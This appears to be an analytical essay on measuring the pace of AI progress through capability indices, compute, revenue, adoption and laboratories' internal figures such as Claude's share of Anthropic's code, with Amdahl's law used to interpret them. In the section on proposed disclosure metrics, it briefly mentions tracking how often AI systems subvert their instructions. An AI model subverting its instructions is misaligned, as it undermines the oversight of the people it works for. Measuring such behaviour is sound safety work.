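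Epoch AI defends its scale by saying that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. This describes how Epoch intends people to read the scale, but it isn't independent evidence that the steps are equal.

Many useful questions don't need a true scale. An observer can ask when models will probably pass a given benchmark, or when they will complete most tasks that take a day, and choose the measure that predicts this best. ECI values can be translated into such terms because each one implies an expected score on every benchmark. A power law for the time horizon can be sound as a claim about task length, and becomes doubtful only when someone presents it as a law of AI progress in general.

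A sudden change of pace also survives a change of scale. If S is any smooth function f of capability, then

pace of S = f′(C) × pace of C

The factor f′(C) is practically the same just before and just after a sudden change in pace, so if the ECI's pace jumps from 7 to 14 points a year, the number of minutes the horizon gains per month also doubles at that moment. A gradual acceleration on one scale may not appear on another, because a curve that bends upwards on one can be straight on the other.

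Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024 on both the capability index and METR's time horizon. This agreement makes the acceleration more credible than any claim about the exact shape of the curve, but only if the way of measuring progress stayed the same. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If those tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did, some of the extra progress may come from the tests. METR's horizon also combines sets of short and long tasks, so its trend could bend in a similar way. A shared change in the tests could therefore explain some of the agreement between the two measures.

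### How the indices do on the three properties

Capability indices register progress at the frontier less often than they seem to. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or one about every 53 days. Claude Fable 5 then held the record from 9 June until at least the end of August, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within a point and a half of it. During those months, nobody could tell from the record whether progress had slowed or the next big model was not out yet. METR's readings are even less regular, and both are worse than paper counts as a monthly measure.

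The ECI has risen very steadily. None of the 13 record-setting models was more than about 2.2 points, or roughly eight weeks of progress, from Epoch's trend line, although Epoch chose the line's starting point with hindsight. The time horizon has grown less steadily. Its doubling time since 2024 is less than half its doubling time over the whole series.

The ECI can't follow a power law in the usual sense because it has no true zero, but we can still report how many points it gains each time a proxy doubles. The time horizon does allow an exponent, though that exponent describes task length.

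Observers can manage revisions by taking both values from the same version of the index when comparing two dates, and by saving each version to see how much earlier values have changed.

The ECI has no maximum in principle, but it may run short of hard tests just as METR did. Under the current rules, a model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for each benchmark's range. Epoch's page for GPT-5.2 gives the best scores so far on six benchmarks, of which four are 94% or higher and two are 83%. If models outgrow the remaining benchmarks faster than researchers can write new ones, the best models will have the least reliable scores.

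### Do higher scores mean more useful work?

Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work tasks is a direct check on how well the ECI reflects practical ability. Even the index's two leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, so a top score does not guarantee that a model can do a research organisation's work to that standard.

The result doesn't show that the index fails to track useful ability. If every model falls below the pass mark, pass/fail results can't show which came closest, just as FrontierMath could not have separated the early GPT models. The ECI also doesn't define a score at which a model becomes good enough to employ. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, whose work may be unusually hard or easy for AI.

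Repeating the same tasks with each new generation of models would tell us more. In an earlier Epoch AI essay, a researcher who tried to get AI agents to do his own job suggested choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and checking how much better AI becomes at them. If the results improved in step with the ECI, the index would have some support from outside benchmarks.

The Remote Labor Index already offers this kind of comparison. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects in which the AI's work was at least as good.

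| Model | ECI in September 2026 | Share of projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |

The model with the highest ECI also did best on the projects, by a wide margin. The other two models are in the opposite order, but their ECI intervals overlap so much that this means little. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the results are consistent with ECI tracking useful ability. The best agent scored only 2.5% when the benchmark came out, and some of the improvement since then comes from better software around the models. Even so, evaluators judged about 84% of Fable 5's projects to be worse than the professional's.

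## Do compute, revenue and laboratories' own figures show the pace?

Tests on freelance projects are closer to useful work than benchmarks are, but somebody has to organise and judge them. The AI industry produces figures in the ordinary course of business on the chips it buys, the money it earns and the work its laboratories do. Many come out every quarter or more often. They are less closely tied to progress, because a company can buy more chips, win more customers or write more code without its models improving at the same rate.

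### Counting chips

The most detailed public series on chips is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch works out from financial reports, analysts' estimates and news stories how many AI chips the largest designers have delivered. It then converts them into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak operations per second / H100's peak operations per second)

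A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each capable of about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The series is fairly prompt. Epoch AI published its estimate of Broadcom's shipments for July to September 2026 on 4 November, about five weeks after the quarter ended. According to Epoch AI, the computing power the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

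Single quarters are less reliable than the long trend. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. If the errors in successive quarters were independent, the error in the change from one quarter to the next would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 in natural logarithms, which is larger than the series' normal growth of 0.23 a quarter. The actual error is smaller, because a wrong assumption about a chip's price affects several quarters in the same direction and partly cancels out of the growth rate.

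Epoch AI's *AI chip production* derives some of its quarterly figures from data for other periods. The financial quarters of Nvidia and Broadcom don't match the calendar, so Epoch assumes that sales were constant within each one and reassigns them to calendar quarters. For other designers, it starts from yearly or half-yearly estimates. In the table, Huawei delivers exactly 100,000 Ascend 910B chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024, and Amazon exactly 250,000 of its first-generation chips, so those rows can't show a change from one quarter to the next.

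New generations of chips also disturb the series. Counting only the H100 and H200, Nvidia's sales fell by 14% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, but in the fourth quarter it also delivered about 201,000 of the newer B200. Growth in the total can also slow between generations. Epoch sees some signs that growth has weakened further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

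### The choice of unit

Compute has no single natural unit, and the growth rate depends on which one an observer chooses.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Raw computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
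| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6.0 months |

The two rows for the latest year describe the same hardware. Raw capacity counts the arithmetic operations the chips can perform. Running an agent, a system that works through a long task by itself, also requires a chip to fetch the model and the record of its work so far from memory for every word or so it produces, so fast memory and fast links between chips can matter more than arithmetic. Epoch therefore built an Inference Performance Index that takes both into account, and by that measure capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year.

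How a chip compares with others can depend on the unit used. Epoch's table counts an H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as only 0.15 of an H100 because it performs far fewer operations per second, even though the H20's memory is faster.

The exponent also depends on the unit. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, its exponent is 8.7/4, or about 2.2, relative to raw computing capacity, and about 1.4 relative to capacity for running agents. Combining the exponent from one series with the growth rate from the other would give a badly wrong estimate of the pace of progress.

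Annual additions to computing power also reveal a change of pace sooner than the total does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the total at the start of that year was 1, the industry added 2. If additions then grow 2.5-fold, the industry adds 5 the next year, and the total rises from 3 to 8. If additions instead stay at 2, the total still rises by 67%, from 3 to 5, even though chip sales have stagnated. However, developers use the whole stock, so the total is the more natural input to a model of progress.

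### Why compute may lead progress

Companies have to install chips before they can use them, and then spend months on experiments, training and testing before they release a model. Epoch counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so its figures should move ahead of capabilities. With a delay of L years, the power law becomes

P(t) = c × X(t − L)^b

While the proxy grows steadily at rate r, its value L years ago is always e^(−rL) times its present value. A delay of L years between the proxy and progress therefore changes only the constant relating them, and nobody can detect it from the data. The delay becomes visible when compute growth speeds up or slows down and progress does the same later.

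Growth in new computing power slowed sharply after 2023. If progress followed new chips after about a year, capabilities should have advanced quickly in 2024 and then slowed. They did speed up in 2024, but the best ECI score kept rising at about 14 points a year, without the expected slowdown. One episode isn't conclusive, and the total stock of computing power grew more smoothly than the amount added. Still, the episode counts against using chip sales alone to predict changes of pace.

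Better methods probably made up part of the difference. If E is efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute, and progress depends on X and E together, then

growth of P = b × (growth of X + growth of E)

An analyst who leaves out efficiency and compares progress with compute alone will find

measured exponent = b × (1 + growth of E / growth of X)

Suppose b is 0.5, efficiency doubles every year and compute grows 2.5-fold. The measured exponent is then 0.88. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold while efficiency keeps doubling, an observer who still uses 0.88 will conclude that progress has slowed by 56%. It has slowed by only 32%, because efficiency kept improving. If new methods stop appearing while chip purchases continue, the observer will instead underestimate the slowdown.

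### Spending and the compute of individual companies

Spending on compute depends on both the amount bought and its price. A company that doubles its budget gets four times as much compute if prices halve, but no more than before if a shortage doubles prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is falling sharply while usage rises even faster, so total spending keeps growing. It reports that the largest cloud companies are expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, but some of that pays for data centre leases, power contracts and maintenance.

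A worldwide count of AI compute includes many chips that have little to do with the frontier, because the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the total. Figures for a single developer avoid this problem. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

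But outsiders know much less about one company's chips than about the whole industry's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's use at between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is 2.5 times the bottom, the same factor by which new computing power grows worldwide in a year.

### Revenue

Revenue is a sign that people find AI useful enough to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not had to publish quarterly accounts, so most of their revenue figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. These figures come out irregularly in announcements and news reports. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the two companies' run rates, which removes the effect of customers switching between them.

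| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the row above, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

Revenue has grown very fast but not steadily, and short-term changes are hard to interpret. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* noted that Anthropic's growth had dropped from 10× a year to 7× since July 2025 and might already be slowing. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in one quarter. You and Bye find that combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. They warn against taking that slowdown literally, because the dates and amounts are too uncertain.

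The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only the share it receives, while Anthropic records the full price. If a customer paid $100 and the provider kept $30, OpenAI would report $70 and Anthropic $100. As long as the share of sales made through cloud providers stays the same, this difference affects the level of reported revenue but not its growth rate. If that share rises, Anthropic's reported revenue grows faster than the money it keeps.

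### Converting revenue into capability

You and Bye mention that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. The group uses revenue as an anchor, with roughly a tenfold increase for every 15 points on the ECI. In symbols, with R for revenue and C for the ECI score,

R = k × 10^(C/15)

Each doubling of revenue then corresponds to about 4.5 points. Revenue is appealing as an anchor because, unlike the ECI, it has a true zero and a meaning outside benchmarks.

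A rough check of the rule is to convert OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue into ECI points and compare the result with the actual rise in the best score.

| Period | Growth in revenue | Rise in ECI implied by the rule | Actual rise in the best ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1× | 7 points | 16 points |
| 2025 | 4.6× | 10 points | 11 points |
| January–August 2026 | 3.5× | 8 points | 9 points |

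The rule works well for 2025 and 2026 but misses more than half of the rise in 2024. The matches for 2025 and 2026 are weak support, since a figure of 15 chosen from recent data would fit those years almost automatically. The poor match for 2024 may reflect a delay, because customers need time to discover what new models can do. Customers may also start paying only when a model passes some level of usefulness, in which case steady progress can produce sudden jumps in revenue. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for many more customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, much as ChatGPT had opened a new market three years earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023.

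Revenue can also grow without progress. You and Bye expect it would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would start using them. They call this diffusion, and it appears in the power law as a drifting constant.

Prices are another complication, because revenue is the amount of use multiplied by the price:

growth of revenue = growth of use + growth of price

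Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token (a word or part of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If a company's revenue from models of a given quality had doubled over that period, its customers would have used more than 20 times as many tokens. A price war could therefore lower revenue while use and capability grew.

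Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an analysis in which demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that such a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards cheaper ones. When a laboratory sells everything its chips can produce, its revenue depends on how many chips it can get and how much it can charge, so a better model may not increase sales straight away. A larger sales team can also raise revenue from an unchanged model, and Epoch lists a fast rise in hiring for go-to-market jobs, such as sales and marketing.

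Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which helps to produce better models, so revenue and compute are not independent evidence of progress. You and Bye describe this loop as a reason to watch revenue closely. It also means revenue and compute could rise together on investors' money for some time, even if each new model were only slightly better than the last.

### Users and adoption

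User counts are easier to understand than revenue, but the share of people or firms using AI cannot exceed 100%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 47% of software developers used AI tools every day. That share can only about double, however much the tools improve.

The adoption rate is a useful measure of how far AI has spread but a poor measure of how fast the frontier is advancing. Adoption typically follows an S-shaped curve, with fast growth in the middle and slow growth near the end. It therefore fails the test of steady growth, and an observer could mistake the end of the curve for a slowdown in AI. The adoption rate also doesn't measure how much people use AI. A firm that asks a chatbot to draft one letter counts the same as a firm that gives agents most of its programming.

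### What laboratories report about themselves

Developers often use new models in their own work before releasing them, so their internal figures could show progress earlier than any public data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several such figures from the first half of 2026.

- Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.
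- The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024.
- In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

Anthropic also built an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings used in the index.

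Whatever happens to AI, shares like these can't keep growing at their early pace, because they can't exceed 100%. An increase from 1% to 26% in six months is 4.7 doublings, or one about every five and a half weeks. At that pace, two more doublings would take the index past 100% before the middle of November.

The share of code written by Claude is also a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced. If engineers keep writing as much as before and Claude adds four lines for each of theirs, Claude's share is 80%, although nobody has saved any time on writing. Anthropic's other figures are consistent with this. If an engineer's total output rises eightfold and the engineer writes a fifth of it, they write 1.6 times as much as before. One Anthropic employee did report having written no code for about five months, but the share alone doesn't show how many others have stopped.

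Anthropic acknowledges that its figure of eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. It also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat smaller than the fourfold gain its staff estimated. People can misjudge how much AI helps them. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, mention a study in which AI slowed some software developers down.

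OpenAI's internal figures grow even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has recently been doubling about every month. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, a typical researcher now uses about $600 worth of tokens a day and some use more than $7,000. If the doubling continued for a year, the typical researcher would use about $2.5 million worth a day. The figure measures consumption, so it would also rise if agents used more tokens to do the same work.

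### Why eight times the code may not double the pace

Anthropic has also stated that it finds no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. If AI speeds up only some steps in research, this is consistent with eight times as much code and a 26-fold rise in the share of research that Claude leads.

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists devised to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors, gives the overall effect. If a fraction p of the original working time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

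overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 5 reviewing it, and 15 choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The table shows what happens to the same amount of research when AI makes writing code faster.

| Change | Hours for the same work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 1.0 |
| Writing is eight times as fast | 22.5 | 1.8 |
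| Writing is eight times as fast, but review takes twice as long | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| Writing takes no time | 20 | 2.0 |

If writing code takes half the time in a project, making it instant would only double the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. Experiments can also limit the pace, because they need chips and take time to run however quickly the code is written.

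By the same formula, if the 26% of work that Claude led in August used to take 26% of the time, and Claude now did it instantly, Anthropic would work 1.35 times as fast. This is only an illustration, since the share of work Claude leads may differ from the share of time it saves, and Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead. If that help made the other 74% 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic would work about twice as fast overall.

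Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes benefited the company, but they did not bring its next model forward by four years.

### A test outside the laboratories

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide evidence from outside the AI companies that the gain from AI shrank at each step from writing code to producing something people use. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 report on their study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

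If both figures described the same programmers, activity would be 2.8 times its old level and releases 1.3 times. The exponent linking them would be

ln 1.3 / ln 2.8 ≈ 0.25

With this exponent, eight times as much code would yield about 1.7 times as many releases, which is consistent with Anthropic not finding a sustained doubling. The comparison is loose because the 180% is an upper figure, a release can be larger or better than earlier ones, and Anthropic's engineers work on different problems from most programmers. But the study makes it risky to treat any count of code as a measure of output.

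Public counts of code have risen sharply all the same. The Next Web reports that GitHub processed about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was processing 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. New counts are available often, but like arXiv's monthly totals, they now partly measure how easily AI can produce what is being counted.

### What companies could disclose

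Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Some early laws require transparency from leading developers but don't focus on signs of automated research. The report recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones.

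Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Several concern safety and human oversight, such as how often AI systems subvert their instructions. The table shows the metrics most directly related to the pace of research.

| Metric | Who could collect it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with tracking software from outside groups | Which steps still depend on people |
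| Capital's share of research spending | Companies, reporting confidentially to governments | Whether computing is replacing staff |
| How companies divide their compute | Companies; outside groups from public sources | How much goes into research |
| Number of researchers | Companies; outside groups from public sources | Whether research needs fewer people |
| Surveys of staff | Companies, with surveys from outside groups | How much faster people think they work |
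| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Companies | How well AI does the same research tasks |

Time records would help most to explain Anthropic's puzzling figures, because they would give a direct estimate of p in Amdahl's law, the share of work that is sped up. Data on capital's share of spending could improve models like Douglas and Verstyuk's. If AI replaces researchers, that share should rise, and the 0.2 exponent their model uses for computing would become too low.

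Self-reporting is a weakness of these proposals. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it gains when people believe Claude writes most of its code. A company worried about regulation might prefer a lower figure. Outsiders therefore can't assume the errors all go in one direction, and the direction may change when the company's interests do. Trials and audits by independent groups would be more convincing, but they cost more and need access to the company.

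Confidentiality makes checking harder still. Chan and colleagues accept that some figures are too commercially sensitive to publish, and suggest sharing them only with auditors or a few government officials, or publishing industry-wide totals. But a total can hide a large change at the company that matters most. If five equally large companies each automate 20% of their research and one jumps to 40%, the industry average rises only to 24%.

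Even honest figures can be impossible to compare when companies define them differently. Chan and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 50% of its new code, while Anthropic reports the share of its merged code that Claude wrote. The two companies may differ in how they count a line that AI suggested and a person edited. Anthropic also uses two baselines for the eightfold rise within one article, 2021–2025 in the introduction and 2024 in the detailed section. These are different claims because engineers were already producing more code in 2025.

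Better data may not settle the main disagreement. The workshop's participants tended to expect either rapid progress towards full automation or a much earlier plateau, and Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may fit both views. Amdahl's law helps explain why. If AI does its share of the work instantly, raising that share from zero to 50% doubles the pace of research, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. The largest gains come from automating the last few human steps, and a record of the first 26% contains little evidence about whether AI can take those over.
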